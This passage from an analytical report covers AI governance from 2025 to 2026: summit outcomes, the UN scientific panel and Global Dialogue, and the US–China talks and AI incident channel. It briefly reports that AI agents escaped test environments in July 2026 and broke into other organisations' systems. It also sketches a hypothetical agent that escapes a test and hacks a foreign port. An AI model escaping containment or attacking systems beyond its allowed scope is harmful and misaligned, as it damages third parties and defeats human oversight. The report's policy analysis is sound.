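The summit could also have promoted both safety and access to AI. Markus Anderljung of GovAI suggested linking programmes that spread AI's benefits to promises by the recipient countries to follow good safety practice, but the summit's statement contains no such link. Such a link would have given poorer countries a reason to care about safety rules and kept France's theme of access. Anderljung also wanted more Chinese companies to sign the Seoul commitments and stronger ways to hold signatories to them.

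### New Delhi and Geneva

India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one. Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against trying to steer the Indian summit back towards Bletchley's goals. He thought a meeting that combined extreme risks, social harms and economic growth would produce weak results on all of them, and that frontier safety needed a separate process with technical and security experts. A narrower process might also be easier for Washington to accept, because it would not require rules for the whole economy. Campos and Touzet relayed a similar proposal to divide future summits into two tracks, one for frontier AI and one for AI in the public interest.

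The New Delhi summit of February 2026 kept the broad approach. Its declaration, like the Paris statement, treated safety as a quality that AI should have, but a regulator would need to know which dangers a developer must prevent.

The United States and China both signed the summit declaration this time. However, the US administration declined to back that month's edition of the International AI Safety Report and rejected global governance in June, so its signature evidently did not mean that it supported most of what the summit series was set up to do.

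The Swiss plans for the Geneva summit in June 2027 leave room for frontier risks, but the theme of innovation and trust does not guarantee that they will be on the agenda. A better indication will be whether the organisers ask the companies that made promises in Seoul to account for them, more than two years after the original deadline.

### What Paris ended

Neither Bletchley nor Seoul had produced a design for controlling frontier AI, so there was none for Paris to abandon. Most of the technical work continued after the summit. The safety institutes ran their largest joint test in July 2025, and Bengio's team wrote a second report.

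Until Paris, each summit had passed its unfinished business on to the next, and the Seoul summit had added deadlines. This was a modest way of holding people to their promises, with no inspectors or penalties, but it gave governments a regular occasion to ask what had happened. The practice stopped at Paris, where governments set no new date for the thresholds, and they did not revive it at New Delhi.

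The larger loss was the shared statement that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, which the United States, China and 26 other countries had signed in 2023. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text repeated it. Even in 2023, some of the agreement was only on wording. Pouget pointed out that France signed at Bletchley while playing down the same risks at home. Harris spent the summit's opening day arguing for a broader idea of safety.

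Losing that wording made a later agreement harder to negotiate, though it did not release any government from a duty. States that no longer agree on which dangers to prevent have to settle that before they can discuss limits or inspections.

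## The United Nations scientific panel and global dialogue

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, Newsday reported, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel presents its findings each year to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a conference open to every government. Neither body can make rules. The United States had doubts about both well before Trump returned to office.

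### From the advisory body to the Global Digital Compact

Guterres set up an advisory body of about 38 experts in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024 and made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a global fund and an AI office in the UN secretariat. The experts had put forward similar ideas earlier that year. According to Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, in March 2024 they proposed to governments:

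- a scientific panel that would report every six months and give early warning of risks;
- a yearly high-level meeting on AI governance;
- a technical forum outside the UN to harmonise standards;
- a partnership with companies to share skills and technology with poorer countries;
- a global fund with $10 billion to start;
- a small AI office in the UN secretariat.

They thought it premature to create an agency with inspectors, so the list contained nothing that would limit a developer.

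The Biden administration still thought the proposals for new UN bodies went too far. In a confidential paper that spring, American officials told other governments that new UN panels, funds or mechanisms were "premature". They wanted existing agencies to do the work. The Food and Agriculture Organization, for example, could study AI and food security. They also doubted that a UN panel could reach consensus on technical questions. The administration did not object to the UN discussing AI, and in March it had led the negotiation of a General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored. But it did not want the UN to have the central role that China favoured. One Chinese diplomat called the UN "the main channel for AI governance".

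World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy, in September 2024. It kept the panel and the dialogue, and the United States joined the consensus despite its earlier objections. The April draft had already cut the target for the fund from $10 billion to $100 million.

### What the drafts lost

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the details from January to August 2025. The drafts differed most on who would choose the scientists and whether governments would later negotiate a text about AI governance.

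| Version (2025) | Who chooses the panel | What governments would negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; the Assembly elects 40 advisers | Nothing |
| 15 May | An independent committee, half of it from states' nominees | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names, considering states' nominees; the Assembly appoints them | A chapter in the later review of the Compact |
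| 24 June | As on 4 June | An Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| 17 July | As before, without the reference to states' nominees | A declaration |
| 26 August (adopted) | As before, with the reference restored | "Common understandings" on priorities |

The May version would also have created a Plenary on AI, a standing body of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). Both the plenary and the independent committee had been removed by 4 June. The new draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), required the panel's reports to be "non-prescriptive" and added wording about the "non-military domain".

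The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, would not support that draft, according to *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital. The bloc wanted states to be firmly in charge and the new bodies to help poorer countries write their own AI policies. Global Partners Digital, by contrast, objected that the draft gave states too much control over choosing the scientists. It also advised against outcomes that only states had negotiated, so both governments and civil society resisted a negotiated text.

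The plan for an Assembly resolution was contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), though it is not clear which governments objected. On 17 July, Chan Valverde (2025), Costa Rica's ambassador, and her Spanish counterpart circulated a version with a declaration instead and gave governments until the next afternoon to object. At least one probably did, since the Assembly adopted a weaker text in August.

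Even the strongest draft would not have controlled frontier AI, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not legally bind states and none of the drafts specified what a resolution on AI governance should contain. Governments gave up a chance to negotiate, but the drafts proposed no limits or inspections.

### What each body may do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for the scientific panel. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General must balance the membership by gender, region and level of technological development. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so the United States and China can hold at most four seats between them.

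The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and publishes one summary report a year, along with thematic briefs. It has no power to test models or demand information from companies. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel could therefore report that a certain kind of model helps people make biological weapons, but it could not recommend that governments ban such models or tell them where to set a risk threshold, the question that ministers had left open after Seoul.

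The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its subjects include safe AI, human rights, human oversight, open models and the shortage of skills and computing power in developing countries. Each meeting ends with a summary by two co-chairs.

Neither body may deal with AI for military purposes. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) points out that this leaves it unclear how they should treat technology with both civil and military uses. Most frontier models have both. Read broadly, the exclusion could prevent the panel from covering AI-enabled cyberattacks by states. The panel seems to have chosen a narrower reading, since it has set up a working group that covers security.

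### Votes, statements and the red lines call

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025 without a vote. The United States could have asked for one. It did so that morning on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and was the only country to oppose that text (United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*).

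The United States was much blunter a month later. At a Security Council debate on 24 September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI and called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. American officials stayed away from the Dialogue's launch the next day, although Microsoft and Meta took part. CSIS saw the speech as a sharper break with earlier American policy than the refusal to sign in Paris. That is true of the general principle of global governance, but the 2024 paper shows that the Biden administration had also opposed creating this panel.

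Two days before Kratsios spoke, Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. In it, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that they would never allow, with robust enforcement. The call gave examples but left governments to choose the red lines and decide who would enforce them. Kratsios's speech left little prospect of American support, and by early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement.

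In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members, whom Guterres had chosen from more than 2,600 candidates (Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach" and urged the UN to concentrate on core missions such as peace and security instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technology (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The panel cannot regulate anything, so the objection is more convincing as a warning about what the UN might do next.

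The 117 to 2 result was also less lopsided than it looks, because 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank.

Supporters wanted different things from the panel. The EU stressed scientific independence, and Britain asked the panel's members to publish their rules for handling evidence and disagreements. China wanted capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) to be a "core issue". The Group of 77 and China called for international frameworks that would include developing countries fairly. In the UN's account of the meeting, nobody asked for limits on frontier models.

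### The first report and the Geneva meeting

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after the vote. Ressa and Bengio, the co-chairs, had described the work to the General Assembly in June (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The members, who came from 33 countries, split into seven working groups and met in person in Madrid in April. The first full report is due in 2027.

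The panel's scope is much wider than that of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads. One of its groups studies advances in AI, and another covers both security and the environment. The rest cover the economy, human rights and democracy, culture and child safety, the management of AI, and its uses in fields such as health and farming. This breadth suits the many governments whose countries have no frontier AI developers, but it leaves less room for catastrophic risks.

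American officials had doubted in 2024 that such a panel could agree on technical matters, but Ressa told the Assembly that consensus across national lines had been "remarkably easy" on most issues. However, 40 people who must all agree tend to settle near the middle, and she asked governments to read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A consensus text gives ministers a clearer message than the range of opinion in the International AI Safety Report, but it will tend to understate the risks that experts disagree about most, including loss of control.

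The panel wrote its report for the first full Dialogue, which El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired in Geneva on 6–7 July. Under the resolution, governments would discuss the findings there but did not have to agree on a text.

### Company leaders at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). The Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, and it has no rule against discussing military AI. The executives spoke amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that the risks now required governments to intervene globally and that self-regulation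 by companies was not enough (Swartz, *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks, Urge Global Standards*, 2026).

Bengio also spoke, describing a danger that no country could contain alone. In reply, the United States rejected international controls and China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

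Altman and Amodei had commercial reasons to want common rules. Both had announced that month that they were slowing development, and a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. Amodei had warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead. They could still be right about the risks, and industry leaders rarely ask for international standards against their own government's wishes.

The American reply also suggests that the choice of UN body was never the main problem. In February the United States had told the UN to keep to peace and security, yet it still refused international controls in the Security Council, which exists for that purpose. It would have little to fear from the Council, where both it and China have a veto.

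### China's support and its motives

China has consistently argued that every country should have a say in AI governance. It sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building in 2024 and voted for the panel. At the Security Council debate in 2025, its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, criticised "high fences around a small yard", meaning American export controls.

CSIS sees this as an attempt to gain soft power and weaken American leadership, since rules that every country must agree on would dilute American influence. Chatham House says China has used UN negotiations to promote strict sovereignty and non-interference. Lynch reported that during the Compact talks, civil society groups worried that China and other authoritarian states wanted more government control over the internet.

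The American plan to spread American technology and standards is also self-interested, and a government with selfish motives can still be a useful partner if others can check what it does. But the panel and the Dialogue do no such checking, so China's support for them does not show whether it would accept limits on its own developers. Its emphasis on non-interference is a reason to doubt that it would, because inspectors would have to interfere in its affairs. A Chinese proposal for a rule that Chinese companies disliked would be better evidence of its willingness.

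### Joining a body that binds no one

The panel and the Dialogue fail all four parts of the test, though governments did not set them up to control frontier AI. The resolution places no duty on any state or company, so there is nothing to verify and no breach to punish. The panel might still help with a later design if it gave governments a common account of the dangers, which they have lacked since the summits stopped repeating the Bletchley wording.

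The 117 votes show that many governments will join a body that places no obligations on them. They gave it no budget of its own. The resolution directs the Secretary-General to support the panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions for the rest. Chatham House warned that the secretariat might come to depend partly on money from technology companies, and in June Bengio had to ask governments to keep paying for in-person meetings. Their reluctance to fund the panel suggests that they were not ready to accept the much larger burden of controlling frontier AI.

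The American vote is more informative, because the United States refused something that would have placed almost no burden on it. The vote shows strong opposition to the UN as a place for governing AI, though a government could hold that view and still accept limits in a smaller group.

Governments can negotiate again at the 2027 Dialogue in New York, where the co-chairs are to seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. These will inform the General Assembly's review of the Compact in the session that opens that September. The Assembly may also decide then whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

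## The United States–China talks of 2026

On 25 September 2026, two days after rejecting international controls on AI at the Security Council, the United States announced an agreement with China to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. In November, according to the American side, the two presidents also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions made with AI. The agreements bring together the two states whose participation matters most, but they contain very little detail. The published texts don't define an incident or specify who would answer a call.

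### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to formal talks on AI at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, the same month as Bletchley. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the American team came from the White House and the state and commerce departments, and the Chinese team came from five government bodies and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

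The two sides seem to have wanted different things from the meeting. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated earlier climate talks. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

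In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, written before the new dialogue began, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Neither government can inspect the other's nuclear command, so neither can verify that the other is complying. But no leader is likely to want a machine to make that decision, so both governments gave up little by agreeing and should find the commitment easy to keep.

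Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results of these talks modest. The Geneva channel lapsed when Trump took office. Asia Society attributes the lapse mainly to how the channel was staffed. Trump's team also had little interest in the dialogue, according to a person quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) who had urged them to continue it.

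### What revived the talks

Three events in 2026 made the two governments more interested, though the first came before the ones that drew the most attention.

In the spring, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, they quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026)). Trump told reporters that they had also discussed possibly working together on guardrails. Asked what kind, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026)).

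In July, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face. The two governments had decided to hold a dialogue two months earlier, but these incidents gave them a concrete reason to want an incident channel. According to *США и Китай создадут канал связи по инцидентам с ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, the models attacked targets in the United States and Mexico, and the developers were slow to find out. The next target could be in China. A Chinese model had also gone beyond the limits of a test, so Beijing could have to make a call about an incident as well as receive one.

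In September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they were slowing development and asked governments to step in. Probably only the American and Chinese governments could get Chinese rivals to slow down too, but the two governments' announcements that month did not address the pace of development.

Political interest in AI safety had only partly returned. Trump still dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi stressed that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). On the morning of 24 September, with Xi already in Washington, Trump wrote that China shared his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

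### The September texts

US and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI since Trump's return on the weekend before the summit. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, focused on the incident channel. Chinese state media reported the AI talks as part of wider trade consultations (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, expected the two sides to try to agree on definitions of basic terms, such as "frontier model".

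Each government published its own account of the result. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and the passages on AI are three sentences long.

| Subject | American text, 25 September | Chinese text, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
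| Purpose | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of SI | The same, for AI |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The texts agree on everything important, mainly because they contain so little. Neither defines a frontier model.

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text uses "AI" instead. For now this is only a difference of vocabulary, but it could become a problem if lawyers had to define an incident. A literal reader of the American version might think it covered only systems far beyond human ability, which would exclude everything that happened in July.

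The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, though a serious incident might involve both. On 29 September, China repeated that it was willing to continue the exchanges (Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). It is not clear whether the November round took place.

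### How an incident channel could work

The main purpose of a channel is to stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that major powers that distrust each other this much could easily read a cyber incident involving AI as deliberate escalation.

Suppose an American company is testing an agent, and the agent gets out and breaks into the computers of a Chinese port operator. A working channel would need roughly these steps:

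1. The company notices what its agent has done.
2. It tells the US government.
3. An official decides that the event is serious enough to report.
4. A named office in Washington contacts a named office in Beijing, and describes what happened and what the company has done to stop it.
5. Chinese experts compare this account with what they find on the port's computers.
6. Beijing replies, perhaps with questions, and decides how to respond.

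Beijing could also use the channel to ask Washington whether it knew anything, if the port operator found the intruder first. This may be the more common case, given how long the developers took to notice in July.

Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. An agent that breaks into a foreign company's network is an obvious case. It is less clear whether the channel should cover an agent that a company stops before it escapes, criminals who use an American model against a Chinese bank, or the theft of a model's weights. A narrow definition would miss useful warnings, but a broad one would require both governments to reveal their companies' failures to a rival several times a month, and they would probably stop doing it. Neither government would report its own spies' use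 of AI under any definition.

The September texts do not say which office on either side would contact the other. The US Treasury led the talks, but it has no obvious expertise in rogue software, unlike the government's AI testing centre. China's lead official in 2024 came from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, whose diplomats could pass on a message but would need engineers to interpret it. The texts also do not require AI companies to tell their governments about incidents, so the governments might have nothing to report through the channel.

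Chinese experts could confirm that the break-in happened, when it started and whether it had stopped. They could not tell from the port's computers whether the agent had acted on its own or on somebody's orders, and a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. To find out, they would need the company's records of the test, which contain commercial secrets and which an intelligence agency could in principle have faked.

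Prompt reporting would help with this last problem. If Washington reported a break-in that China had not yet found, the report would be fairly convincing, because it would give up access that a spy would want to keep. An apology made after China had traced the attack would be much less convincing. The channel would therefore work best with a duty to report quickly, which neither text contains.

### The comparison with a nuclear hotline

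Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", a hotline for written messages that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline let leaders explain themselves in a crisis without waiting hours for a telegram, and the AI channel has the same basic purpose.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is less helpful in other ways. Governments own nuclear weapons and usually know where they are, whereas private companies own most frontier models, and anyone can run an open one. Each side could detect missile launches with its own radar and satellites, so it did not have to rely on the other's word. A nuclear explosion is also rare and unmistakable, whereas a break-in by an AI agent could easily look like ordinary espionage, because the United States and China already accuse each other of hacking regularly.

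An AI channel would probably be used more often than a nuclear one, mostly for less dramatic events. It might therefore be better to give it to technical staff who talk every week than to reserve it for presidents in an emergency. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact. A channel also helps only if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

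### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Most accounts of what they agreed on AI come from the American side.

Bessent described an understanding on military AI the next day on CNBC, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him at length. He put it in three ways:

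- humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first rule would cover every military decision made with AI, including a drone's choice of target, and would restrict both armed forces a good deal. The third would cover only the start of a major operation, so an army could comply by having a general approve an attack and leaving everything afterwards to machines. That rule might not restrict either side, since it is hard to imagine a government launching a major operation with no human involved.

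The understanding is broader than the one in Lima, which concerned only nuclear weapons. It may also be weaker, because a person can be "involved" in a decision while having little "control" over it, as when an officer has ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets.

The Chinese embassy's account is more general. *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (News Made Clear, 2026) reports that, in this account, Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but the account sets out no specific new rules. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but China could easily deny an agreement that only the United States has spelled out. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

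The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave NBC after the meeting. He said, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," but acknowledged that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He told Fox News that both leaders supported safety regulations and would work on reasonable ones.

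The same day, Trump told the summit that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, but that AI's harmful aspects needed careful management. These statements are compatible if he wants a few rules that he and Xi settle between themselves. That would still be a change from September, when he expected no guardrails. However, the change is in what he is willing to say, and it is not yet clear what he would accept.

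### A first step, or a symbol

There is a reasonable case that these talks are a real beginning. The two governments had gone more than two years without official talks on AI, and an administration hostile to global AI governance chose to resume them. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management as an effort to make the relationship more durable. A channel meant to help governments that distrust each other can also be useful before trust develops.

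The nuclear precedent gives some support to this view. Washington and Moscow had a hotline for eight years before they agreed, in 1971, to use it to notify each other immediately of certain accidents with nuclear weapons.

Sceptics can point out that neither side has given up much. Talks about risks do not restrict any company. The 2024 dialogue also looked like a first step, but it ended at the next change of administration. "Minimum guardrails" has not yet been defined, and the military understanding may rule out only things that neither army planned to do.

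People who make this argument often cite new US chip restrictions. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Analysts thought the new restrictions would test the truce between the two countries (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026)).

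Bessent argued that competition has "nothing to do with" the military understanding. He is right that the two can coexist, since the United States kept its embargo on advanced technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating arms treaties with it. The chip curbs are therefore poor evidence that the incident channel is a sham.

Competition and chip controls are greater obstacles to an ambitious agreement than to a modest one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and a government that believes this has little reason to accept a shared limit. Under several proposed AI treaties, states that break the rules would lose access to chips. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it has less left to threaten. It could offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspections, but nothing announced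 in September or November points to such an offer. Brookings lists the link to chip controls among the questions the dialogue has to settle, along with open models and China's access to American ones.

The incident channel looks like a modest first step, and the rest is mostly symbolic so far. Using the channel would at least require a concession, because a government would have to admit to a rival that one of its companies had lost control of a model.

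### The four-part test

| Arrangement | Who is bound | Duty | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Both governments | To meet and exchange views | Nobody, though a missed meeting would be obvious | Nothing stated |
| Incident channel | Both governments | To set it up; no stated duty to report anything | Nobody | Nothing stated |
| Military understanding | Both governments, by Bessent's account | To keep a human involved, at least in launching major operations | Nobody | Nothing stated |
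| "Minimum guardrails" | Unclear | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

None of these is a working design. The military understanding comes closest to a rule, but it would be extremely hard to verify, because an inspector cannot tell from the wreckage of a target whether a person approved the strike.

The incident channel could become a small working agreement without much new technology. The two governments would need to list the incidents that each must report, set a deadline of perhaps 24 hours, and require their own companies to report to them first. Technical staff could compare records afterwards. The penalty could be as mild as a formal complaint at the next round of the dialogue, since the ozone treaty also began with weak enforcement. The agreement would give both governments regular practice in checking each other's claims about AI, which they would need for any limit on training,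 though it would not itself stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

The two countries could probably also agree on some other dangers. The Tsinghua centre argues that neither country gains if small groups or individuals can use AI to misuse biology in ways once possible only for advanced state laboratories. Both governments could require their developers to test models for this ability without letting foreign inspectors in, although each would then have to trust the other's tests. An agreement to limit the most capable models is much further away, because each side would have to give up something it hopes to use against the other.

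Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Unfinished tariff cuts and the trade truce are likely to take up much of the time, but the two leaders could still settle the simplest open question about the channel, which is who will answer on each side.

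## Why governments' support fell

Economic competition was probably the main reason governments' support for AI safety fell. It had changed French policy by late 2023, more than a year before Trump returned to office and reversed American policy in a day. Company lobbying and the lack of a visible disaster also contributed. Governments stopped writing about severe risks and dropped some planned laws, but they kept paying for tests.

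### What fell and what did not

Some people doubt that governments retreated, since their support at Bletchley was only verbal. Checking this means looking at funding and laws as well as official texts.

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) follows the statements of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. The think tank CEPA compared the summit declarations. The budget figures come from a spending plan by Britain's technology department (DSIT, 2025) and from Gates and Szakal at NIST.

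| Measure | 2023–2024 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| G7 texts | A code of conduct asks developers to test for biological threats and "self-replicating" models | The 2025 statement never uses the word "safety" and worries mainly about power grids and countries missing out |
| Summit declarations | Bletchley describes catastrophic harm | New Delhi uses neither "risk" nor "safety" |
| British institute | £100 million over two years | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30 |
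| American centre | $10 million a year | About the same, with a request for $28 million in fiscal year 2027 |
| Planned laws | Congress explores AI bills; the EU considers a directive on liability for AI | Congress considers banning most state AI laws; the EU withdraws the directive; Britain keeps delaying its bill |

Counting words is a crude method, and neither article describes a systematic way of coding the texts. The New Delhi declaration still calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", as Brookings notes. But the G7 texts changed in content as well as vocabulary, since the 2025 statement doesn't mention biological threats or deepfake fraud.

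The budgets suggest that neither government wanted to end this work. DSIT describes the British figure as enough to maintain current operations, and the government promised more money in October 2026. In Washington, the administration asked to more than double the testing centre's budget while cutting NIST as a whole from about $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding projects that Congress had earmarked. However, the American request justified the money partly by the need to analyse Chinese models and secure American "dominance".

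The sceptics are therefore right about the declarations, which bound nobody, but wrong about the few measures that placed burdens on companies. Trump cancelled Biden's reporting requirement, and France turned against the EU rules it had proposed for general-purpose models. Some lawmakers instead added regulation, and Kraus counts 18 new AI laws in California alone.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a 2026 position paper, argues that each change to an institute's name or a summit's theme had its own cause, although all of the changes moved away from checking for catastrophic risks before release. Because they all went in the same direction, the changes probably also had some causes that were common across countries.

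### Changes of government

If elections caused the retreat, each government should have turned when its leaders changed. Only the United States clearly fits.

| Government | New leadership | Turn away from frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| France | None | Late 2023 |
| European Commission | Same president since 2019 | First half of 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Labour, July 2024 | Early 2025, with a partial return in late 2026 |
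| United States | Trump, January 2025 | January 2025 |

Kraus ranks the Trump administration first among the causes and suggests that other leaders may have avoided AI policies that would annoy it. This could explain the G7 statement of 2025, which needed American agreement, and part of the change in Britain, which was trying to avoid tariffs. But as Kraus acknowledges, Trump's election cannot explain what France had done a year earlier.

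DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) mentions new leadership in Brussels as well as Washington. However, Ursula von der Leyen was only starting a second term, and her Commission had proposed the AI Act in her first.

The change of governing party also explains little in Britain. Labour came to power promising AI legislation, so its election should have brought more regulation than Sunak wanted. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), says Labour instead concentrated on attracting American investment. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, nevertheless said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", a remark RUSI quoted after the Paris summit. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that by October 2026 Britain,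 still under Labour, was again presenting itself as a leader on AI rules.

### Competition and DeepSeek

If competition explains the fall in support, governments should have withdrawn it when they had an industry to protect or feared falling behind, whoever was in power. France fits this explanation well. In 2022 it proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models. The French AI company Mistral then raised €105 million. About eighteen months after its proposal, France joined Germany and Italy in calling for voluntary self-regulation, so that European companies could "emerge" in the global race.

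The wider European debate followed the same logic. Kraus cites estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%, leaving about a tenth for everyone else. A European government that restrained its own developers would therefore do little to slow frontier AI development and might lose its small share of the industry. At the Paris summit, Macron promised simpler rules and said Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world", according to DFRLab. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the AI Act.

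In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model good enough to cause record losses in Nvidia's shares. One Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment". R1 probably added to the sense of a race in the weeks before the Paris summit. RUSI also recorded a Bank of China plan from those weeks to put $137 billion into AI infrastructure. R1 came too late to explain France's choices or Trump's campaign promise to repeal Biden's order. Governments could equally have taken DeepSeek's success as a reason for talks that included China, because limits that left China out had become less useful, but few seem to have done so in 2025.

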